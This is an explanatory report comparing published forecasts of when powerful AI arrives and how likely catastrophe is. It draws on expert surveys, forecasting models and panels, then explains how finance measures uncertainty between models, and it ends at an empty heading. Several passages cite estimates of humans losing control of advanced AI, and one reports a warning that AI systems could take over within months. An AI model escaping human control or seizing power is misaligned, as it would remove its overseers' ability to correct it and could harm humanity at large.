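# Disagreement between forecasting models in AI risk estimates

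## What does it mean for an AI risk estimate to depend on the model?

An AI risk estimate is a forecast of when powerful artificial intelligence will arrive and how much harm it may do. Different forecasting methods can give arrival dates decades apart. In October 2023, a team led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do everything better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pooled answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047 when the question was about every task, and by 2116 when it was about every occupation.

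A model is any explicit procedure that turns inputs (data, judgments, assumptions) into a forecast. A survey and the rule its organisers use to combine the answers together count as a model.

### From arrival to harm

The usual way to build a risk estimate is to multiply three quantities:

risk by year T = P(arrival by T) × P(harm, given arrival) × size of the harm

The survey's two dates show how the first term affects the product. Around 2050, the answers about tasks imply roughly a 50% chance of arrival, while the answers about occupations imply nearer 20%. Adamczewski (2024) reran the original calculation for occupations in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and got a 20% chance by 2051. Suppose that arrival brings a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The answers about tasks then give a 5% chance of catastrophe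 and an expected loss of 40 million lives, and the answers about occupations give 2% and 16 million. Both calculations make the same assumption about how dangerous AI is, so the final estimates differ by the same ratio as the arrival probabilities.

That is the simple case, in which the chance of harm is the same whenever AI arrives. If that chance varies with the date or speed of arrival, the arrival model affects the result twice. There is some evidence that forecasters think it does. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. Panelists estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If progress to 2030 is slow, and AI is merely a capable assistant, the median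 expert put that chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work, the figures rise to 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

Combining those conditional figures into one estimate requires a probability for rapid progress, p. If slow progress is the only alternative, the risk by 2100 is 2% + 8% × p, so an arrival model that sets p at 10% gives 2.8%, and one that sets it at 50% gives 6%. The institute published no p alongside these forecasts. The panel's first report gave a figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030, which can be mistaken for p. That figure was the panelists' forecast of the share of the panel that would pick that scenario in 2030, not its probability. The institute reworded the report after readers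 objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

The chain also leaves out harms that don't require general AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that systems well short of general intelligence might be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology.

### Four families of model

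Most published arrival dates come from one of four kinds of model.

Compute extrapolation starts from the growth of computing power ("compute") and of the efficiency with which software uses it. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built a small version with eight parameters, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In his model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, while software efficiency is improving fivefold a year at the start of 2026. The product of compute and software efficiency, called "effective compute", determines the share f of AI research that AI can do. That share follows an S-shaped curve and was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Human researchers concentrate on the remaining work, which multiplies their labour by 1/(1 − f), so it doubles when AI does half the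 work. Software then improves faster, and f rises again. Kwa runs the model many times with randomly drawn parameters to get a distribution of dates. The median run reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032.

In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used the biological anchors method, which estimates how much computation nature used to produce human-level intelligence and projects when someone could afford to use that much to train an AI. The estimates run from about 10^24 operations, a low estimate for one human brain over a lifetime, to 10^52, a high estimate for the whole of evolution. Cotra weighted them and combined them with projections of hardware prices, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed timeline forecasts using 2022 data, lists the result as a 47% chance by 2050 of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes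 the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with a median of 2052. By 2022 Cotra's personal median had moved to 2040.

Expert elicitation takes judgments as its input, and the estimate also depends on how those judgments are combined. In the AI Impacts survey, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves to get the 2047 and 2116 dates. When Adamczewski merged the two questions and took medians instead of means, the result was 2073.

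A trend fit needs a measured series, a curve fitted to it and a threshold. One popular series is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Another series is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses uplift to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than do without it. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's inputs were a current uplift of 2, a threshold of 20, and a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1). That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂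 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The main weakness of a trend fit is that its forecast depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project's full model has a parameter that governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. METR found that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and Kwa suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the parameter's value.

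### Width within a model, spread between models

Within-model uncertainty is the width of the probability distribution that a single model gives. A model set is the list of models that somebody has accepted as plausible, and model spread is the difference between the highest and lowest answers those models give to the same question. The August 2026 forecasts from the AI Futures Project have both within-model uncertainty and model spread. Each forecaster weighted the same three methods for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive and then applied personal judgment, so each forecast counts as a separate model. All the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

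| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters' medians span 26 months, which is the model spread. The time from the 10% date to the 90% date is a little over three years for Kokotajlo, 23 years for Halstead and 43 years for Lifland. The forecasters are far apart on how late the milestone might come, even though their medians are close.

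Whether uncertainty shows up as spread between models or as a wide distribution within one model depends partly on how the forecaster sets up the models. For example, the growth parameter can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Fixing the parameter at each extreme gives two models that disagree by 21 years, while putting a probability distribution over it gives one model with a wide distribution. The uncertainty about the parameter is the same in both cases, so a forecaster can shrink the spread between models just by putting a distribution over an uncertain assumption.

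Model uncertainty, not knowing which model is right, helps explain why estimates differ, and it can show up over time as well as across a set of models. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the shift to smaller assumed speed-ups in AI research before full automation. In November 2026 the dates jumped earlier, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, applied several methods to a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. That is a narrow spread, but the methods are hardly independent, since they rely on METR's estimate, self-reported speed-ups and Anthropic's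 own figures.

### Disagreements that are not about the model

Model spread is only meaningful when the models forecast the same thing, and AI forecasts often don't. Sarma and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI more strictly, as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date for that is 2050, assuming that it happens this century and that most of the panel agrees it has. The gap between that date and Kokotajlo's 2027 date for an Automated Coder is not a model spread, because an Automated Coder could exist for years before any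 system met the institute's definition. Some forecasts also date the first working system while others date its effect on the economy, so a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

The gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to classify. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation of occupations should closely follow full automation of tasks, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ. If respondents had the same event in mind, the gap is an effect of wording and belongs in the model spread. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some respondents may have taken the question about occupations to mean actual adoption, although it told them to consider only feasibility. In that case, part of the gap comes from a difference in definition.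 The survey's two answer formats provide a clearer example of model spread. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. For the same event, machines becoming better than humans at every task, the date with a 50% probability was 34 years away in one format and 17 in the other.

Forecasting cannot settle which events should be called "AI risk", or how many smaller events weigh as much as one larger event, because these are value judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, against the 1% to 5% for a catastrophe on the scale of a tenth of humanity. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts but choose differently because they weigh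 security against innovation differently.

### Risk and ambiguity

Economists since Frank Knight have distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot attach a precise probability to the outcome. Rama Cont's *Model uncertainty and its impact on the pricing of derivative instruments* (2004) brings the distinction into finance and uses "ambiguity" for cases where a decision maker faces several candidate probabilities for the same event. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people dislike ambiguity over and above risk. The standard illustration uses two urns, one with 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People tend to choose the first urn when offered a prize for drawing red, and again when offered the same prize for drawing black. No single probability for the second urn can justify both choices,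 because together they imply that red and black each have less than an even chance there, and the two chances must add up to one. Having several models of AI arrival and no agreed way to choose among them is like drawing from the second urn, while having one trusted model is like drawing from the first. The classical reply, associated with Leonard Savage, is to assign probabilities to the models too and average, which turns ambiguity back into risk, but Cont objects that few people have any basis for those weights.

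### Reporting, pricing and reserving

Finance took up the subject because of losses. In March 1997 Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi announced that its New York derivatives unit had lost $83 million because an internal model overvalued a portfolio of interest-rate swaps and options. Cont asks whether a bank can make provision for such errors as it does for market and credit risk. Making provision is one of three possible responses to a spread between models, and an invented example shows how they differ. An insurer covers a loss of $100 million. Its reference model, which supplies its headline estimate, gives a 1% yearly chance of that loss, and a rival model that the insurer also finds plausible gives 3%.

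Reporting the disagreement means publishing the spread of estimates. The insurer states a risk of 1% and adds that another admissible model gives 3%. This gives its customers more information without moving any money.

Pricing means charging someone for the spread. The expected loss under the reference model is $1 million, and the insurer charges more than that because the model may be wrong. The insurer keeps this extra charge, called a loading, even if the reference model turns out to be right.

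Reserving means holding something back in case the reference model is wrong. The insurer might charge $1 million and set aside another $2 million of its own, the difference between the two models' expected losses, until it has grounds to trust the lower figure. A reserve can also be time or probability. A regulator reserves time if it finishes its safety rules by the earliest date in the model set, even though the reference model would allow five more years. A forecaster reserves probability by leaving 5% unassigned to cover arrival dates that none of the models produces.

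## How far apart are the published AI forecasts?

Forecasters now give dates for powerful AI that range from 2027 to 2116, and much of that spread exists because they are dating different events. The table lists the main forecasts made or published in 2025 and 2026. Rows with the same letter contain forecasts of the same event, so a reader can subtract one date from another. A dash marks an event that appears in only one row.

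Metaculus, one of the sources, is a website that combines its users' forecasts on public questions. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update reported that the median was February 2033 on 4 September. The AI Futures Project places the Superhuman AI Researcher after the Automated Coder. This later milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

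| Forecast made | Source | Event | 50% chance by | Same event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Grace and colleagues, question about tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | A |
| October 2023 | Grace and colleagues, question about occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | A (disputed) |
| February 2026 | METR, eight-parameter model | AI automates over 99% of AI research and development | 2032 | – |
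| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, given that this happens before 2100 | 2050 | B |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | As above | 2047 | B |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | AI completes software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success | 2030 | C |
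| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | As above | 2028 | C |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, general public | As above | 2037 | C |
| August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's forecast | Automated Coder | November 2027 | D |
| August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues, Halstead's forecast | Automated Coder | January 2029 | D |
| August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues, Lifland's forecast | Automated Coder | January 2030 | D |
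| September 2026 | Metaculus users | AGI under the platform's own criteria | February 2033 | – |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues, several methods | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | – |

Excluding the researcher survey, forecasts in rows with the same letter differ by at most nine years. That gap is between superforecasters and the general public on eight-hour software tasks. Experts and superforecasters differ by three years on AGI.

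The institute's two AGI dates are conditional, so its overall forecast is later than they suggest. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% roughly midway between 2050 and 2065, around 2057, which is seven years after the headline date of 2050. This is an approximation, because it multiplies medians from separate questions.

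The forecasts also rest on different conditions. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, while the institute's question has no such condition. Someone who thinks a long international pause is likely could accept every technical claim the AI Futures Project makes and still give the institute a much later date.

Forecasts of different events can still be compared if one event is clearly harder to reach. In November the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks (Top-Expert-Dominating AI) will arrive before 2028. The institute's AGI needs less skill, since it only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional. Anyone who gives the harder event a 35% chance by the end of 2027 should give at least that much to an AI with the lesser skill. The institute's median expert gives its AGI about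 a 20% chance by 2039. The institute also requires a commercial release, a limit on cost and agreement among the panel, which could add some years but are unlikely to add eleven. The panel answered six months before METR published its estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, so new information may explain part of the difference.

METR's 2032 forecast and the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast are a closer pair. Kwa treats METR's model as a forecast of the time to an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher, though it forecasts more than 99% automation, which is not quite either. The model is deliberately conservative. It assumes that software efficiency doesn't speed up by itself, that AI never automates the last of the research work, and that fast progress on automated tasks cannot make up for slow progress on the rest. In Kwa's tests, the date depended most on two parameters: how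 quickly software improvements get harder to find, and how much more capable AI must become to automate a further share of the work. Both would have to take unfavourable values to push the date past 2036. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before then, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

### How the dates have moved

Older forecasts are mostly of historical interest. Sarma and colleagues report that computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Cotra assumed in the biological anchors report, and that analysts who put newer trends into such models get central dates around 2030 instead of 2050. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the researcher survey, the 50% date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for occupations from 2164 to 2116. The 13-year change for tasks is larger than the spread within letters B, C or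 D.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates carries more weight because it appears across independent methods. But it is easy to overstate how independent the methods are, because survey respondents, platform users and modellers all see the same new AI systems and benchmark results. Their forecasts would tend to move together even if that evidence were misleading.

Forecasters can change their dates without getting closer to agreement. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that over the first three months of the year, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August the two medians were November 2027 and January 2030. Each was about two years earlier than at the start of 2026, but they were still a little over two years apart.

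In November, after METR's estimate, all the project's forecasters expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In their model, that milestone comes after the Automated Coder, so Lifland's August forecast of January 2030 for the coder is out of date. Their disagreement had fallen sharply within three months because that one estimate changed all their forecasts.

### One survey, three sets of dates

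The 69-year gap marked A comes from a single survey of one population of researchers in one month. Adamczewski reanalysed the answers to find out how much of the result came from the researchers and how much from the analysts.

Grace and colleagues combined the respondents' fitted curves by taking the mean probability for each year. Adamczewski took the median instead, used a more flexible family of curves, and gave the questions about tasks and occupations equal weight when merging them.

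| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

For occupations, Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives 2110, while Grace and colleagues published 2116, a small difference compared with the others. The original method's 80% dates are 2110 for tasks and 2843 for occupations, a much wider gap than between the 50% dates. Merging the questions and taking medians gives an 80% date of 2103, earlier than either.

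The wording of the question has a large effect. One question was about tasks and the other about occupations. Respondents also answered a series of questions about particular jobs before the question about occupations, and only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption.

The answer format seems to have mattered less for occupations than for tasks, where it changed the predicted wait by a factor of two. For occupations, respondents asked for a year gave a median of 40 years for a 10% chance, and those asked for a probability gave a median of 10% at 50 years.

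The choice between the mean and the median also changes the result a great deal. Suppose five people give probabilities of 2%, 3%, 5%, 60% and 90% for some year. Their mean is 32% but their median is 5%, because the two high answers raise the mean without affecting the median. The answers about occupations have this shape for 2040 and 2060, when most respondents gave very low probabilities and a few gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. For 2500, most respondents consider full automation nearly certain, but a minority gives lower probabilities, which keeps the mean below 80% until 2843.

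Averaging years instead of probabilities would be worse, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years. Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, it gives about 3.2%, and for 0.1% and 10% it gives 1.0%, while the ordinary mean stays near 5% in both cases. The method fails on the survey data because many people answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the result. It works if the extreme answers are first replaced with milder ones. Replacing everything below 10% with 10% and everything above 90% with 90% gives roughly the same result as the ordinary mean. Adamczewski finds that too severe, since the survey itself asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance.

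Replacing the gamma curves that Grace and colleagues used with ones that pass through every point barely changes the combined result, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it cannot pass through every possible set of three points, and it fits some individuals badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which makes the odds 777 times too high.

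Adamczewski considers the switch to flexible curves very likely an improvement, but its effect is minimal. The switch to the median has the largest numerical effect, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that it is better. Adamczewski prefers the median for convenience, because it gives the same answer whether the analyst combines probabilities or years. The 2073 date is therefore no more authoritative than 2047 or 2110. It mainly shows how far reasonable analysts can move a date without collecting new data.

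Disagreement among the respondents is wider still. The middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Earlier charts of the survey showed a narrow band around the average curve. This band showed the uncertainty in the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of opinion. Adamczewski concedes that part of the real range comes from the survey's wording, and that a purist might say the experts have no stable opinion.

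Readers who see either date usually see only the earlier one, for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. Repetition has made the date for tasks the standard reference.

### Definitions, wording and what remains

Sarma and colleagues trace disagreement between forecasters to differences of definition, effects of question wording, and disputes that survive when both are the same.

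Many of the gaps between letters in the table come from differences in definition. Sarma and colleagues separate the first working system from its deployment in widely used products, and both from its effect on the economy. These stages can be decades apart. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electric power. That lag may not apply to AI, because software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Platforms such as Metaculus need checkable criteria, which makes the target narrower and easier to reach, and probably makes their forecast dates earlier than those from surveys.

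Question wording can shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the definition is the same. It is hard to tell whether the 69-year gap in the researcher survey comes from wording or definitions. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to definitions in one place, arguing that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, and to framing in another. The survey's instruction to ignore adoption supports the framing explanation.

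One of the three remaining factual disputes is whether developers can reach AGI by training larger versions of current systems or will need a new approach. Supporters of scaling point out that performance has improved predictably as computing power has grown by several orders of magnitude. Critics answer that the systems still fail on unfamiliar problems and may lack a working model of the world. Sarma and colleagues expect training runs costing $10 billion or more to be the best test, provided that evaluators use new kinds of tasks instead of familiar benchmarks.

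Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will change the economy once it is capable enough. The evidence on current systems is mixed and changes quickly. In 2025, a randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed they were faster. By February 2026, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but considered this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April, an internal survey at Anthropic gave an average speed-up of four times, which Lifland and colleagues think is probably too high.

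The remaining question is how quickly AI will improve after it can do most AI research. Years of progress could happen in months if automated research produces better AI that speeds up research further. But if progress depends on chips, data or experiments that AI cannot speed up, a decade could pass between full automation of research and superintelligence.

When people expect AGI depends largely on how far they think deep learning can go. In Sarma and colleagues' scheme, those who expect scaling to be enough put AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think it will take some targeted new ideas put it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who expect deep learning to hit fundamental limits put it in the 2050s or later. People can therefore agree on what AGI means and still differ by at least two decades on when it will arrive.

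Kokotajlo and Lifland, the two main forecasters at the AI Futures Project, share a definition, a model and a data set, so their disagreement can, unusually, be traced to individual parameters. In April, Kokotajlo's median parameters gave June 2028 for the Automated Coder and Lifland's gave November 2029, a gap of 17 months. In a comment on the project's update, Lifland changed Kokotajlo's parameters one at a time to Lifland's values. Lengthening the current doubling time of the time horizon from 4 months to 4.5 moved the date to October 2028. Raising the time horizon an AI needs, at 80% success, to count as an Automated Coder from one year of human work to 125 years moved the date to December 2029, one month after Lifland's.

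A single parameter accounts for 14 of the 18 months by which Lifland moved the date. Lifland traces the difference to how reliable the AI must be and how to count the time for projects that many people work on at once. The two forecasters use the same definition of the milestone but disagree about what it requires. Another commenter objected that the definition depends on a purely hypothetical choice, because no company will ever have to pick between losing its engineers and losing its AI. The project accepted the weakness and asked for a better idea.

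METR's November estimate provided a test of the dispute about how fast AI will improve. Sarma and colleagues had written that the most direct evidence would be measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues converted into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's August model had given that level less than a 4% chance for November. Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many sceptics remain.

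Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts most of METR's findings. He argues, however, that the estimate concerns the automation of AI research and doesn't show whether automated research leads to AI that beats top experts everywhere. People who expect such AI to take a long time usually dispute that step, because progress in other fields may depend on data that AI researchers cannot generate themselves. Someone who believed in this limit before November has no reason to change their mind. Tadepalli also thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration.

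This objection to the forecast of top-expert AI is fair, but it is much weaker against the forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher. The new evidence has narrowed the range of plausible dates for automated research much more than the range for what comes after.

### The range of catastrophe estimates

The gaps are proportionally larger for the chance of disaster. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in *Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Existential Risk* (2025). The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians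 were 3% and 0.38%.

With a world population of eight billion, those two extinction estimates imply expected losses of 240 million and about 30 million lives. Sarma and colleagues note that the groups still disagreed substantially after months of structured discussion, and suggest that skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away.

The tournament is now more than four years old. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the institute's 2026 panel gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe of the same size, compared with 12% from the tournament's AI experts. Different people took part, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

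In 2026 the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If the tournament's two groups had shared that figure, and if a catastrophe required AGI, their estimates would imply that the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrived, and the superforecasters at about 2.7%. Almost all of the gap would then come from disagreement about how dangerous AI is, rather than when it arrives. But the superforecasters of 2022 may well have thought AGI less likely to arrive before 2100, in which case timing would explain some of the gap.

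The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) studied 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median estimate was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics, about 170 times lower. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. The researchers also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. Learning the answer to one of the best of these would be expected to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

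The same groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. The ratio between the groups' estimates fell from about 170 to 1.3 when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. Many of the sceptics evidently thought AI was dangerous but doubted that the worst would happen this century.

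Wording affects these probabilities as it affects dates. Grace and colleagues asked separate groups of researchers about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% when the question concerned future AI advances in general, and 10% when it concerned only the inability of humans to control advanced AI. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. The twofold difference comes from the question, and it gives a rough idea of how much wording might contribute to other gaps between forecasts.

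Recent warnings are harder to place in the range. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. This warning may matter to someone deciding what to do, but it can't be compared numerically with 0.38% or 12% because it doesn't include a probability and a takeover need not kill anyone.

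## How does finance put a number on model uncertainty?

Banks trade derivatives, which are contracts whose payoff depends on the price of something else, such as a share or an interest rate. Some derivatives trade all day, so a bank can look up their prices. One example is a call option on a large share index, which pays the amount by which the index exceeds a fixed level (the strike) on a fixed date, and nothing if the index ends below it. Banks write other derivatives for a single customer, and nobody quotes prices for those. The bank needs a value for its accounts, so it calculates one with a model.

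A pricing model assigns probabilities to the paths that the underlying asset's price might take. The value of a derivative is its average payoff under those probabilities, adjusted for interest. Cont treats the probabilities, which are not forecasts, as a record of what the market will pay. Leaving interest aside, the probability of an event in a pricing model is today's price of a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. The bank chooses the model's parameters to reproduce quoted prices, then uses the model to value everything else. However, many models reproduce the same quoted prices and give different values for the remaining contracts.

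### The losses of 1997

Reinbach's *Models Can Help Banks Avoid Losses* reports that Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi blamed its loss on bad modelling. It also cites the risk consultant Tanya Styblo Beder, who counted $22 billion of publicly disclosed derivatives losses since 1983. Beder advised banks to compare models. She said that if five models, run under many assumptions, give almost the same number, a bank can have very high confidence in its modelling.

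NatWest Markets, the investment banking arm of a British bank, announced a £50 million loss on interest-rate options on 28 February 1997. Two weeks later the figure was £85 million, as Shirreff reports in *Lessons from NatWest*, and dealers elsewhere described the mispricing as an open secret. Models were only part of the problem. The Independent reported that an inquiry by lawyers and accountants found "deliberate concealment" and weak internal controls. Risk managers at other banks were more sympathetic, telling IPE, a magazine for pension investors, that NatWest had mistakenly believed that option pricing is an exact science. Someone who believes that is unlikely to check the subjective parts of a price for errors.

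Cont cites an estimate that model risk caused $5 billion of derivatives losses in 1999. Most discussion of model risk was still qualitative then, and Cont set out in a 2004 paper to express it as an amount of money.

### From quoted prices to a range

Cont starts with the benchmark instruments, the derivatives that have a quoted price. A quote usually consists of a bid, which dealers will pay, and a slightly higher ask, which they charge. The model set then contains only models whose value for every benchmark lies between the bid and the ask. This is calibration to benchmarks: a model has to reproduce the known prices before its other answers count. Each admitted model gives a value for the contract without a price, X. The highest of these is the upper value, the lowest is the lower value, and the measure of model uncertainty, μ, is the difference:

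μ(X) = max E_Q[X] − min E_Q[X], over all models Q with bid_i ≤ E_Q[H_i] ≤ ask_i for every benchmark H_i

Here E_Q[X] is the value of X under model Q. The measure is the spread of these values across models that pass an entry test, and the choice of test matters a great deal. An older method, superhedging, admits every model that allows no riskless profit and has the same possible events as a base model. Its price ranges are often so wide that Cont calls them useless for comparison with market prices.

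An example adapted from Cont shows how two models can match the same benchmark price and still disagree. Suppose the only benchmark is a one-year call, and its price implies a volatility of 20%, where volatility measures the size of price swings as a yearly percentage. That price fixes the average of the squared volatility over the year, but not how the volatility varies within it. One admissible model has a volatility of 20% throughout. Another has 25% for the first six months and about 13% for the next six, because 0.25² and 0.13² average roughly 0.2². Both models price the one-year call correctly. But for a six-month call with a strike of 100, on an asset that trades at 100 and with no interest, the first model gives a price of 5.64 and the second gives 7.04, so μ, the difference between them, is 1.40.

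Within either model, a trader can remove all market risk, the risk of loss from price movements, from the six-month call by buying and selling the underlying asset in the right amounts. But those amounts depend on the assumed volatility, and the hedge fails if the other model is correct. If dealers began to quote a price for the six-month call, at least one of the two models would fail the entry test and the uncertainty would disappear.

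### What the measure has to satisfy

Cont sets out the properties that a sensible measure should have and proves that the range has them.

If an instrument has a quoted price, its model uncertainty should be no larger than its bid-ask spread. The entry test guarantees this because it admits only models whose price for the instrument lies within that spread.

A contract should also have no model uncertainty if a trader can replicate it without relying on a model. Trading the underlying asset has an expected gain of zero in every pricing model, so adding such trades to a contract doesn't change either end of the range. Traders can also build some positions from quoted options, such as a "butterfly", in which a trader buys one call with a low strike and one with a high strike, and sells two with a strike in between. The position has market risk because it can lose money when the asset moves.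 But its value is a sum of quoted prices, so the only uncertainty about that value comes from the bid–ask gaps.

Diversification should never increase model uncertainty. Suppose that contract X is worth 10 under one model and 6 under another, and contract Y is worth 3 and 7, so each has a range of 4. A portfolio of half of each is worth 6.5 under both models, so its range is zero. If Y were worth 7 and 3 instead, the first model would give the higher value for both contracts, and the portfolio's range would be 4. This is the average of the two contracts' ranges, which is the most the portfolio's range can be.

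Finally, the measure should be an amount of money, so that a bank can compare it with a portfolio's market value and market risk. The quoted prices also fix its scale, because doubling μ could make a benchmark's uncertainty larger than its bid–ask gap, which would violate the first requirement. Doubling a valid general risk measure, by contrast, usually gives another valid one.

Cont does not distinguish uncertainty about parameters from uncertainty about the type of model. Two parameter settings of one formula give two sets of probabilities, so Cont counts them as two models. Under this rule, each value of the AI Futures Project's growth parameter would count as a separate model, however the forecasters described the parameter.

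### The barrier option

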